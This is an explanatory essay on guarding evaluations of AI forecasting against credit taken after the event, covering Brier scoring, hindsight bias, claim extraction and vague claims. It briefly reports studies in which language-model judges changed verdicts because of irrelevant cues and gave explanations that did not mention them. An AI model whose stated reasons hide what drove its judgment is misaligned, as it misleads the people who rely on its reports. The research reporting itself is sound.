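# Guarding tests of AI forecasting against credit taken after the event

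## What a forecast is and what it takes to earn credit for one

Forecasting means stating what will happen, or how likely it is to happen, while the outcome is still unknown. Weather services, central banks and intelligence agencies have long made forecasts, and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now make them too. Good forecasts help people make decisions. Forecasting is also useful for testing AI. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, points out that one way to judge an AI system is to ask it something nobody yet knows.

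By late 2026, AI forecasters were close to the best humans in live tests. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people who were consistently accurate in past forecasting tournaments. In December, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that a team of ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck.

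With systems this good, a claim that a model foresaw an event sounds plausible, and people may accept it on weak evidence. That evidence may be only a passage of old output that seems, on rereading, to describe what later happened. Whether the passage deserves credit depends on what the model had specified before the event and what other people added afterward.

### Forecast, postdiction and credit taken afterwards

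A forecast is a statement about an outcome not yet known to the forecaster, fixed at a stated date. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) formalize this in their survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. An information set I contains everything available strictly before the decision time t. A query q names the target, the deadline or the rule for settling the question, and the kind of answer wanted. The forecaster then reports probabilities for the target using only I, and the outcome becomes known only later. The query comes before the answer, so the forecaster cannot change the question afterwards.

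Postdiction means treating an earlier statement as a prediction of an event only once the event is known. Suppose someone asks a language model in January for a survey of risks to shipping, and one of its forty sentences reads "disruption at a major chokepoint could raise freight costs". In June a ship runs aground and closes a canal. A reader finds the sentence and claims that the model predicted the grounding. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, use the word more broadly, for any use of known data to explain why something happened. They regard postdiction as vital for discovering possibilities that nobody had considered, but they object when people generate an idea from some data and then count the same data as a test of it.

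Retrospective credit-taking means scoring a postdiction as a success when that success depends on choices about claims, meanings or matches made after the outcome was known. The reader of the shipping survey picked one sentence out of forty, decided that "disruption" covered a grounding, and decided that June was soon enough. If events in June had been different, the reader would have made different choices and quite possibly still counted a success.

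Retrospective credit-taking differs from fraud because it can be sincere, with every date correct and every quotation genuine. The American psychic Tamara Rand, by contrast, forged a date. In a 1981 television interview she warned that President Reagan was in danger from someone with the initials "J. H.", but she had recorded it the day after John Hinckley shot him. Nosek and colleagues argue that good intentions don't protect researchers from taking credit retrospectively, because memory and motivated reasoning work outside conscious control. Researchers may misremember the original purpose of a study as closer to what they found, and hindsight bias, the tendency to see outcomes as more predictable after the fact, may convince them that they expected the result. One of their examples is a biomedical researcher who predicts that a treatment will "improve health", measures five health outcomes,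 and then decides, without dishonesty, that the one that improved is the most relevant. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* makes the same point about researchers who form hypotheses after seeing their results and present them as prior ones. They may do this unintentionally, and it produces overconfidence in the finding either way. An evaluator's honesty is therefore not enough to establish that a system has earned its credit.

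### What a creditable forecast needs

What does settle it is a fairly short list of things, nearly all of which have to exist before the outcome does.

1. A fixed claim, in words that nobody edits later. "Disruption at a major chokepoint" would have to become something like "the Suez Canal will close to all traffic for at least 24 hours in a row".
2. A date on which the forecaster made the claim, and a deadline by which it has to come true. A claim without a deadline can wait for decades.
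3. A probability. "Could" is compatible with 2 percent and with 60 percent.
4. A rule for judging the claim: which source decides, what counts as a closure, and who rules on a borderline case.
5. A complete list of the other forecasts that the same forecaster made in the same exercise, misses included.
6. A comparison with chance or with a rival. If the canal closed for a day in one year out of ten, anyone with an almanac could say "10 percent".

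A single striking success, however well documented, gives no evidence about the last two. Nosek and colleagues describe the same problem in ordinary statistics. Researchers commonly take a result seriously if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than one time in twenty. Such a result is decent evidence if they ran one test but much weaker evidence if they ran 20, 200 or 2,000, and a reader who sees only that result can't tell how many they ran. A completeness rule also needs someone to enforce it. In *Foresight Arena*, a paper describing a public test for AI forecasting systems, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) warn that whoever controls the record of forecasts can report some results and suppress others, and that a verified track record is worth money.

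### Scoring probabilities

A 70 percent forecast of a single event is neither right nor wrong, but forecasts of many events can be checked for calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent chance happen, and likewise for every other probability used.

Calibration by itself is a weak demand, though. Someone who knows that it rains on three days in ten, and says "30 percent" every morning, will be well calibrated and no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The usual score therefore measures calibration together with the ability to tell one occasion from another. This is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

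Brier score = (1/n) × the sum of (p − x)² over all n forecasts

Lower is better. Take three forecasts of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, and suppose that the first event happens and the other two do not.

| Forecast p | Outcome x | (p − x)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 (yes) | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0 (no) | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0 (no) | 0.36 |

The sum is 0.41 and the score is 0.137, which is better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 0.5 every time. Leaving out the one miss, the forecast of 0.6, lowers the score to 0.025, less than a fifth of what it was, although the forecaster's skill hasn't changed. The reason for leaving it out might be respectable. Perhaps the third question really was badly worded, and nobody looked closely at the wording until the forecast turned out wrong.

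ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's contest comparing AI systems with people, uses an index on which a perfect forecaster would get 100 and one who always answers 50 percent would get 50. Superforecasters get 68.9. As Harford explains, a forecaster would get the same score by giving 68.9 percent to every event that happened and 31.1 percent to every event that didn't. That corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, much better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50 percent but well short of a perfect 0.

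The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked through ten rain forecasts that scored 0.095 on the modern scale (his own version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure). It rained on three of the ten occasions. Saying 0.3 every time would have scored 0.21, the best possible score for a constant forecast. But nobody knew in advance that the figure would be 0.3, so an evaluator who uses it as the baseline is relying on information from after the event. A forecaster relying on a long-run rain frequency of 0.2 would have scored 0.22, and Brier pointed out that past climate records are what an unskilled forecaster would actually have had.

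Brier also checked calibration on a longer series of 85 forecasts. When the stated chance of rain was below 20 percent, it rained 7 percent of the time, which is consistent with the forecasts. When the stated chance was 80 percent or more, it rained only half the time.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov separate the two qualities with a 1973 decomposition of the Brier score. The score equals the uncertainty in the questions, plus the calibration error, minus a term for how well the forecasts sort events that happen from events that don't. The uncertainty term is o(1 − o), where o is the share of events that happened, and forecasters can't change it. A raw score therefore means little without a rival's score on the same questions, because a set of near-certainties produces low scores for everybody.

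### Why the score rewards honesty, and when it stops

Brier's worry was that forecasters would start "playing the system", stating whatever the scoring favoured in place of what they believed. Under his score there is nothing to play for, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p. With probability q the event happens and the penalty is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it does not, and the penalty is p². The expected penalty is

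q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report. The term before it is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so only the honest report minimizes the expected penalty. A forecaster who believes 0.6 and reports 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24. Reporting 0.9 to look decisive raises the expected penalty to 0.33.

Statisticians call a score with this property proper, and some popular scores lack it. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, lists the linear score as one of these. It awards the probability given to whatever happened, so a forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.6 expects to score 0.52 by reporting 0.6 and 0.60 by reporting 1. The review also lists the skill score, the percentage by which a forecaster's Brier score improves on a simple baseline. To compare an AI system with a prediction market, Nechepurenko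 and Shuvalov avoid the skill score's problem by subtracting instead of dividing. They take the Brier score of the market price and deduct the system's. If the market price is 0.60, the system's forecast is 0.80 and the event happens, the system gains 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. One such gain proves very little. By their calculation, an 80 percent chance of detecting a true average edge of 0.02 requires about 350 settled forecasts.

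The proof depends on both outcomes counting, each in proportion to its chance. Let someone choose afterwards which forecasts to count, and that no longer holds. Say that a forecast stays in the record with chance a if the event happened and chance b if it did not. Among the forecasts that survive, the share of events that happened is no longer q but

q′ = aq / (aq + b(1 − q)).

The same algebra now applies with q′ in place of q, so the best report is q′. If an event has a true chance of 0.3, and every "yes" case stays in while half of the "no" cases drop out, the best report is about 0.46. If all the "no" cases drop out, the best report is 1, and a forecaster who always reports 1 gets a perfect score.

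Selecting forecasts by whether they succeeded is cruder still. A forecaster who knows nothing can toss a coin to choose 0 or 1 for every question, then discard the misses. About half the forecasts remain, with a Brier score of zero.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) sets out the general version of the argument and tests it by simulation. The simulation drew 10,000 outcomes from a partly predictable process. One forecaster made the best possible use of the predictable part, and another took the same forecasts and added 2.5 to each. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the good forecaster and 6.96 for the biased one. Over the highest 5 percent of outcomes alone, it was 2.12 for the good forecaster and 1.61 for the biased one, so the biased forecaster scored better. The paper connects this with the 2007–08 financial crisis, after which much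 attention went to economists who had predicted it. When the predictable part was strong enough, the good forecaster stayed ahead even on the extreme cases. Selecting cases by their outcome therefore misleads mainly when events are hard to foresee, and those are the events for which people most want to know who saw them coming.

An evaluator can select forecasts without harm if the choice uses only what the forecaster said at the time, for example by looking only at forecasts above 0.8. Lerch and colleagues object to selecting cases by what happened.

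### The forms in which people test AI foresight

Most tests of AI forecasting use questions about the probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, where people have already written the terms. It generates others from time series, such as economic indicators and share prices, using templates specified in advance.

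A system can also forecast numbers directly. It sees a time series up to some date and assigns probabilities to its possible next values. A common score for this is the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for the question "will the value be at or below z?" over every possible z. In both kinds of forecast, the claim, the deadline and the means of judging exist before the system answers.

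Free text lacks most of the items on the list. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) treats it as an open problem how far the success of AI forecasters extends beyond traditional questions, and text that nobody wrote to answer a question is very different from those. Research ideas are one example. In *HindSight* (2026), a model proposes ideas from the literature before a cutoff, and later papers count as matches if their text is similar enough by a numerical measure. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), systems read the machine-learning papers on a topic up to a given month and write five ideas. For each idea, a program retrieves the ten most similar papers from roughly the next four months. A second language model then judges each paper, giving marks from 0 to 3 for whether the problem agrees, whether the method agrees,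 and how specifically the paper carries out the idea. An idea earns credit if the first two marks add up to at least 5 and the third is at least 2.

That is a matching rule, which decides whether an event or a paper counts as fulfilling a claim. Fixing it in advance is a safeguard, but it still leaves a good deal to judgment. In one example, a model had proposed an automated search for ways to get past a chatbot's safety training by planning tactics over several turns. The judge accepted a paper whose system chose among seven ready-made attacks and rejected another whose system discovered its own. The two papers had identical marks for problem and method, and differed by one point on the third. The ideas also carry no probabilities, so they can be scored only by counting hits, not with a Brier score.

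Risk reports are even less precise. An AI system may write pages on what could go wrong with a technology or a region without including a single deadline, and Xu and colleagues leave such narrative commentary out of their survey because nobody can score it. To make a report scorable, someone first has to extract its claims, which means turning the text into a list of separate statements that can be judged true or false. They can do this on the day the report is finished. If they instead extract claims from the January shipping survey in July, with the canal still in the news, they will find it hard to leave out the sentence about chokepoints.

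## Reading predictions into a text once the outcome is known

Someone who extracts claims from an old report has to read it as though the outcome were still unknown. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people can do this, and have found that people mostly do it badly without noticing.

### What knowing the outcome does to a reader

The classic experiments come from Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted in 2003. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The passage left out how the event ended, and the students estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. For the war, these were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group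 read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating the outcome, which was different for each group, so three of the four read a false one.

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events, for a total of 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than students who had read no ending. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points, and false endings raised the probability as much as true ones. English-speaking students who had read no ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8 percent, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 percent.

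The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each statement in the passage was to the outcome. This task is closer to what a claim extractor does than the better-known part of the experiment. Students who knew no ending gave the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" 4.28, those who thought the British had won gave it 5.78, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. The rating for a statement that the campaign "was not glorious" rose from 4.50 with no ending to 5.89 with a Gurkha victory. The ending therefore changed which statements seemed to matter, even though all the students read the same passage.

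A higher probability after the event isn't always a mistake. Fischhoff concedes that someone who learns that the Gurkhas won may have learned something about wars of that kind. To deal with this objection, he ran a second experiment in which new students read the passages with endings and had to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their estimates for the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who really did not know, and the difference between 9.2 and 10.8 was small enough to be chance. In a third experiment, students had to guess how uninformed students had answered, and their guesses for the reported outcomes were 8.7 points too high.

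People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested this in *I Knew It Would Happen*, using President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before the trips, students gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Between two weeks and several months later, the same students had to fill in the form again, without warning, with the numbers they had originally given. About three-quarters of them tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67 percent after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57 percent tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which is hard to tell from chance.

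The students believed that 10 percent of the events they had actually given no chance had happened. But almost none of the events they remembered giving less than a 30 percent chance had happened, so they had little reason to think they needed to improve.

*Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), divides the bias into memory distortion ("I said it would happen"), a sense of inevitability ("it had to happen") and a sense of foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"). An AI system's report is saved in a file, so nobody has to remember what it said, but this protects only against memory distortion. The parts can also change in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' recalled expectations shifted toward the outcome while their ratings of how inevitable and foreseeable it had been went down.

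### How large the bias is, and how little warnings help

The effect is modest on average. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a difference between averages of 0.39 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.03. A correlation of 0.17 converts to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two reviews roughly agree. Both suggest that the effect is larger for almanac-style general-knowledge questions, so it may be smaller for the real events that a grader of AI reports deals with.

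Attempts to reduce the bias have a poor record. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that included such an attempt did not produce smaller effects than other studies. Roese and Vohs are more hopeful about one method, making people think through other causal explanations for the outcome. An extractor could adapt this by asking, before listing a sentence, whether they would have listed it if the canal had stayed open. This seems worth doing, but I would not expect it to work as well as keeping the outcome from the extractor.

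There are also doubts about how general the bias is. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study. One from 2021 with 890 participants succeeded, with an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and the entry records the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. To test whether researchers show the bias about their own results, Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, asked 351 people presenting posters at conferences how expected their findings seemed. Those who had recorded their plans in advance answered no differently from those who had not. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports that Blank and colleagues concluded the field had overestimated how general hindsight bias is. Their survey relied on people's own accounts of what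 they had expected, and participants had chosen for themselves whether to preregister, so it can't settle much on its own.

Still, a modest bias can matter a good deal in claim extraction, because an extractor makes dozens of small decisions about one text and knowing the outcome affects all of them.

### "Almost right" and "right but early"

Forecasters also have reasons to defend themselves. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over roughly two decades, and in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he described how they defended forecasts that had turned out wrong. Some argued that they had been almost right. An expert who had forecast that Quebec would leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by little more than one percentage point. Others said that they had been right but early, and that the event was still coming.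 Others blamed an outside shock that nobody could have foreseen, or said that they had made the right mistake.

Any of these defences may be true in a given case, and Quebec did come close. They are suspect because experts whose forecasts had failed used them more than those whose forecasts had succeeded, and people who had been right seldom volunteered that they had been almost wrong. Accepting "almost right" loosens the rule for what counts as a match, and accepting "right but early" removes the deadline. If the grader doesn't also mark down narrow successes, these allowances can only raise the score.

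### Whether language models show the same bias as judges

AI developers now often use one language model to grade another's output, so it would be useful to know whether models also show hindsight bias, but there is little direct evidence.

Jhang (2026) ran the most careful recent test, reported in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, and published the hypotheses and analysis plan before the main data collection. The models read 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In one condition, they estimated how likely an outcome was. In another, they learned that it had happened, then had to set that aside and reconstruct a prediction from the situation alone. Human-style hindsight would raise the second estimate, but it was slightly lower on average in all four model configurations that qualified for this test, including GPT-6.1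 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Without the instruction to set the outcome aside, Sonnet's estimates were 3.93 points higher. Jhang also mentions work by Matsuura and colleagues (2026) on clinical timelines, where models' judgments shifted with the outcome in a way that looks like hindsight.

Grading a text is a different task from estimating a probability, and research on models as graders has mostly looked at irrelevant information other than a known outcome. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) covers judges that see a score from an earlier evaluation. On the numerical task where the researchers tried remedies, neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced that score's influence. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), the researchers added cues about where an answer came from, how old it was and who had written it. Judges often changed their verdicts and gave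 explanations that did not mention the cue.

None of these experiments had a model search an old report for predictions, so they don't show whether hindsight would affect such a search, or by how much. They do give a reason not to rely on a model judge's own explanation of why it counted a sentence as a prediction.

### How a late extractor raises the score

Extracting claims from free text requires deciding which sentences contain claims, how to split or merge them into separate statements, how to fill in missing dates and subjects, and what to do with hedges such as "may" and "could".

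Suppose an AI system writes a ten-sentence report in January on a city's electricity supply. The same day, one reader lists every prediction in the report. She gives each a deadline of 31 December unless the text has its own, and puts sentences that only mention a possibility on a separate, unscored list. A second reader, who is also honest, does the same job in December, when he knows how the year went.

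| Sentence in the report | What happened | January reader | December reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Electricity demand will rise this year. | It rose 2 percent. | Hit | Hit |
| 2. New data centres will account for most of the increase. | Electric cars did. | Miss | Left out: explains sentence 1 |
| 3. The grid may struggle in a hot summer. | It struggled in August. | Possibility, no score | Merged with sentence 4 |
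| 4. Transformer failures could cause local blackouts. | A transformer fire in the August heat cut off one district. | Possibility, no score | Hit, together with sentence 3 |
| 5. Household prices should stay roughly flat. | They rose 11 percent. | Miss | Miss |
| 6. The offshore wind farm will open by the end of June. | It opened in September. | Miss | Hit: "will open this year" |
| 7. Gas will remain the largest source of power. | It did. | Hit | Hit |
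| 8. A cyberattack on the network can't be ruled out. | None occurred. | Possibility, no score | Left out: only a caution |
| 9. Regulators are expected to approve a second undersea cable. | They postponed the decision. | Miss | Left out: other people's expectation |
| 10. Overall, supply will be more reliable than last year. | Hours of outage doubled. | Miss | Left out: too general |

The January reader finds two hits among seven claims, or 29 percent. The December reader finds four among five, or 80 percent.

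His score rises from two out of seven to four out of five in four steps. He first leaves out sentence 9, because it reports what other people expect, and sentence 10, because it is a summary. That leaves two hits out of five. He then decides that sentence 2 only explains sentence 1 and merges them, so the score becomes two out of four. The wind farm did open, so he treats June as a detail, writes "this year" instead, and has three out of four. Finally, he joins sentences 3 and 4 and drops "may" and "could" to get "transformer failures in a hot summer will cause a local blackout", which brings the score to four out of five.

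The last claim will impress people most, but it isn't in the report. The system never connected transformers with heat or predicted that anything would fail. If the December reader also adds the missing place, "in the eastern district", the report will look uncannily accurate.

He could have defended each of these decisions to a colleague, but like the reader of the shipping survey, he would have decided differently if the year had gone differently. If the transformers had held and the regulators had approved the cable, with the other rows unchanged, he would have listed sentence 9 as a forecast, passed over sentences 3 and 4 as routine cautions, and again found four hits out of five.

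Splitting claims can change the hit rate as much as merging them. Gas was the largest source of power in every month of the year, so an extractor could turn sentence 7 into twelve monthly claims. Making only that change to the January list would raise the result from two hits out of seven to 13 out of 18, or 72 percent.

The January list is also only one possible reading. Another January reader might have scored the three possibilities as ordinary claims. Two of them came true, so the score would have been four hits out of ten, or 40 percent. But readers who don't know the outcome are as likely to lower the score as to raise it, so their errors should largely cancel over many reports, while the December reader's errors all shift the score in the same direction.

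### Ray Kurzweil's predictions and their graders

In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which includes a chapter on what the world would be like in 2009. He graded the chapter himself in 2010. By his count, it contained 147 predictions, of which 115 were entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. His admirers usually quote a figure of 86 percent, which combines the first two groups. That figure therefore includes the "essentially correct" predictions, which he thought were right but early, off by only a year or two.

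Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organized another grading in 2013. He divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them to volunteers from the online forum LessWrong, who could mark each one true, weakly true, weakly false, false or undecided. Their verdicts split about evenly between right and wrong. Armstrong thought this was a good result for forecasts made ten years ahead, and it may well be, but it is far below 86 percent.

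Armstrong's list divides the text into 25 more statements than Kurzweil's, but this can explain only part of the gap. Even if all 25 were false and all 127 of Kurzweil's successes remained successes, the score would be 127 out of 172, or 74 percent. On those assumptions, the extra statements account for at most about twelve points, so most of the difference has to come from judgments about what the statements meant and whether the world of 2009 matched them.

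Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the chapter on 2019, this time using 105 statements and 34 volunteers. More than half of the ratings were plainly "false". In a 2022 essay on the track records of futurists, the programmer Dan Luu was harsher still, putting Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent on a set of predictions Luu had selected himself.

These gradings don't isolate the effect of late extraction. Kurzweil, unlike the volunteers, had a reputation at stake, the rating scales were different, and everyone knew what had happened before they started grading. Armstrong's volunteers were also all readers of one forum. The comparison does show that the "86 percent correct" figure reflects Kurzweil's grading as well as his book, so it isn't a fact about the book alone.

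A later project tried to extract predictions more systematically. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to examine how well the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had predicted the future. The researchers collected several hundred predictions from the writers' nonfiction. For each one, they recorded the original wording, a verdict and an estimate of its difficulty. Asimov had the best record and Heinlein the worst.

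Going through whole bodies of work is much better than quoting a few famous successes, such as Clarke's early proposal for communications satellites, because it brings in forgotten misses. Publishing the list also lets other people argue with it, as Luu did. But the researchers were reading in 2022 and knew which of Clarke's remarks had turned out to be about something real. Fischhoff's relevance ratings suggest that those remarks would have stood out to them. The difficulty ratings have the same weakness, because it is hard to judge how surprising satellites would have seemed to someone who had never heard of one.

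### Extraction by readers who do not know the outcome

The obvious defence is to give the job of extracting claims to people or models who don't know what happened. Two of them should separately mark every sentence in the text as a claim or not a claim, so that there is a record of what they excluded. The evaluator should report how well the two agreed before a third person settles their differences.

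Even careful readers will disagree a fair amount about whether a passage predicted an outcome. In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) had two trained annotators mark passages in 50 news articles that could trigger any of nine cognitive biases in a reader. The task is similar to identifying predictions because wording alone doesn't decide whether a passage qualifies. The annotators had a written codebook and two rounds of practice. Their agreement on which articles contained a given trigger was 0.53 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

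Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Suppose two readers of a ten-sentence report each mark seven sentences as claims and agree about eight of the ten. They would be expected to agree on 58 percent of the sentences by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, so 80 percent agreement can be much less impressive than it sounds.

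The overlap between Fettach and De Bie's annotators on exactly which words carried the trigger was 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the disagreement was about how strict to be. One annotator found appeals to negativity in 24 articles and the other in 11. Two claim extractors could differ in the same way about how firm a sentence has to be before it counts as a forecast. The evaluator can score the report using each extractor's list and publish both results. For the electricity report, that would give a range of 29 to 40 percent, and readers could see that 80 percent is well outside it.

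Finding people who don't know the outcome is easy for obscure events and close to impossible for famous ones. Fischhoff chose a forgotten colonial war for this reason. Any informed adult who now reads a forecast of the 2024 US presidential election already knows who won.

### Whether a model can be blind

A language model has the same problem if its training data include the outcome. Even if an evaluator starts a fresh copy that has been shown no news, that copy still has the knowledge from training.

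Telling a model to ignore information about an outcome from its training data does not work well enough. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only information from before January 2023. Some of the events ended before the models' training data did, and others came later. If the models could follow the instruction, they should have scored about equally well on both sets. The instruction closed 48 percent of the gap in scores, and only a third of it for politics and geopolitics.

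The models' written reasoning gave little sign of this. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8 percent of explanations contained no reference to anything after the cutoff, yet these models had larger remaining gaps than the others. When a model is used to extract claims, the outcome could therefore shape its list even if an evaluator finds no mention of the outcome in its reasoning.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that withholding information from models worked better than asking them to disregard it. They gave two models decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. When they asked a model what it would have decided had it not known those facts, its answers moved further from those it gave without them. For GPT-4.1,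 the average distance rose from 3.85 to 9.24 in log-odds. Showing the model a redacted version later in the same conversation did not restore the original blind answers. Sending the redacted version to a fresh copy of the model restored them, because that copy had no access to the removed facts.

That solution only partly works here. If the outcome is in the instructions or in a news article attached to the report, a fresh copy of the model run without them has no access to it there, but an outcome in the model's training data can't be redacted. Removing names and dates from the report might make the event harder to recognize, but it would also remove what the extractor needs to write a precise claim.

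It is better to use a model whose training ended before the event. Stated cutoff dates are a poor guide. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model's knowledge may run a few months past its official cutoff, partly because developers sometimes add later data from users, and hidden instructions can also leak information. The release date is safer, since most developers don't change a version's weights after release. A model released before the event, with no web search or recent documents, can't have information about the outcome. The system that wrote the report could itself be used, if someone has kept that version.

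A model that doesn't know the outcome may still be poor at finding predictions in a text. Fettach and De Bie tested six leading models on their news articles, and the best scored 0.22 at locating the triggers, compared with 0.50 between the two human annotators. The models tended to mark passages that had the right surface cues, even when those passages didn't fit the codebook's description. A model that extracts predictions this way might list every sentence containing "will" and miss a forecast phrased as advice, so someone who also doesn't know the outcome has to check its list against the whole text.

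## Vague wording and claims that many outcomes would fulfil

Someone who extracts claims without knowing the outcome keeps hindsight out of the list, but the list can't be more precise than the report it comes from. If the report's author wrote "tensions in the region will continue", a careful reader in January will list that sentence, and a judge in December will almost certainly mark it as a hit.

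### Breadth

The breadth of a claim is the chance that a judge would count it as fulfilled whatever the forecaster knew. To work it out, take every way the future could go, multiply how likely each one was beforehand by the chance that the judge would accept it as a match, and add up the results:

breadth = sum over all futures f of P(f) × P(judge accepts f)

When the terms of a claim leave nothing to judgment, the second factor is always 0 or 1, and breadth is the base rate of the event. If the Suez Canal closes for a day in one year out of ten, the claim that it will do so this year has a breadth of 10 percent. With looser terms, breadth also depends on who judges the claim, so the same claim can be broader with a lenient judge than with a strict one.

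Vague wording is a problem when it lets a claim be fulfilled by outcomes that were likely anyway. A precise claim can still be broad. "The world's population will be above one billion next year" is precise, but almost every plausible outcome would fulfil it. A vague claim can also be narrow. Someone who wrote in mid-2019 that a pandemic would close schools across the world in 2020 would have deserved a great deal of credit, even without defining "across the world", because hardly any of the outcomes people then expected would have come close to fulfilling the claim.

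A claim can be vague about the event, the deadline, the degree or the probability. The sentence from the January shipping survey, "disruption at a major chokepoint could raise freight costs", is vague about all four. It doesn't name the chokepoint or define disruption, so it's unclear whether a strike would count. It has no deadline, and a canal with a 10 percent chance of closing each year, independently of other years, has a 65 percent chance of closing at least once in ten years. It sets no minimum increase in costs, although freight costs rise slightly in many weeks, and "could" doesn't specify a probability.

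The word "could" makes the probability vague, which removes the outcomes that would count as misses without adding any that count as hits. If every canal stays open and freight gets cheaper, it will still be true that a disruption could have raised costs.

### How much a hit is worth

The strength of a hit as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a forecaster with real foresight would have scored the hit, divided by the chance that one without foresight would have. The second chance is the breadth of the claim. Suppose an evaluator initially puts the chance that a system has foresight at 20 percent, and the system then makes one claim.

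| | Narrow claim | Broad claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hit with foresight | 60% | 95% |
| Chance of a hit without foresight (breadth) | 10% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio of a hit | 6 | 1.19 |
| Evaluator's belief in foresight after a hit | 60% | 23% |
| Evaluator's belief in foresight after a miss | 10% | 6% |

The hit on the broad claim barely changes the evaluator's mind. More skill wouldn't help much, because even for a perfect forecaster, who is always right, the likelihood ratio is only 1 divided by the claim's breadth, or 1.25 here. The system would need eleven independent hits in a row on claims like the broad one to provide as much evidence as one hit on the narrow claim.

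A miss on a broad claim should count heavily against a forecasting system. But broad claims often include "could" or "may", and then nobody records the miss.

### A personality sketch that fitted everyone

The psychologist Bertram Forer ran an experiment that in effect measured breadth directly. As Forer (1949) reported in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, he gave the 39 students in his introductory class a questionnaire about topics such as their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches contained the same thirteen statements, most of them from an astrology book Forer had found at a newsstand.

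The students gave the sketch an average rating of 4.3, on a scale from 0 to 5, for how well it revealed their personality, and only five rated it below 4. On average they accepted 10.2 of the thirteen statements as true of themselves. Forer had used nothing from the questionnaires, so the share of students who accepted a statement is an estimate of how widely it applies. Of the 39 students, 38 accepted "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", but only 12 accepted "Some of your aspirations tend to be pretty unrealistic", which shows that an astrology book can contain some fairly narrow claims.

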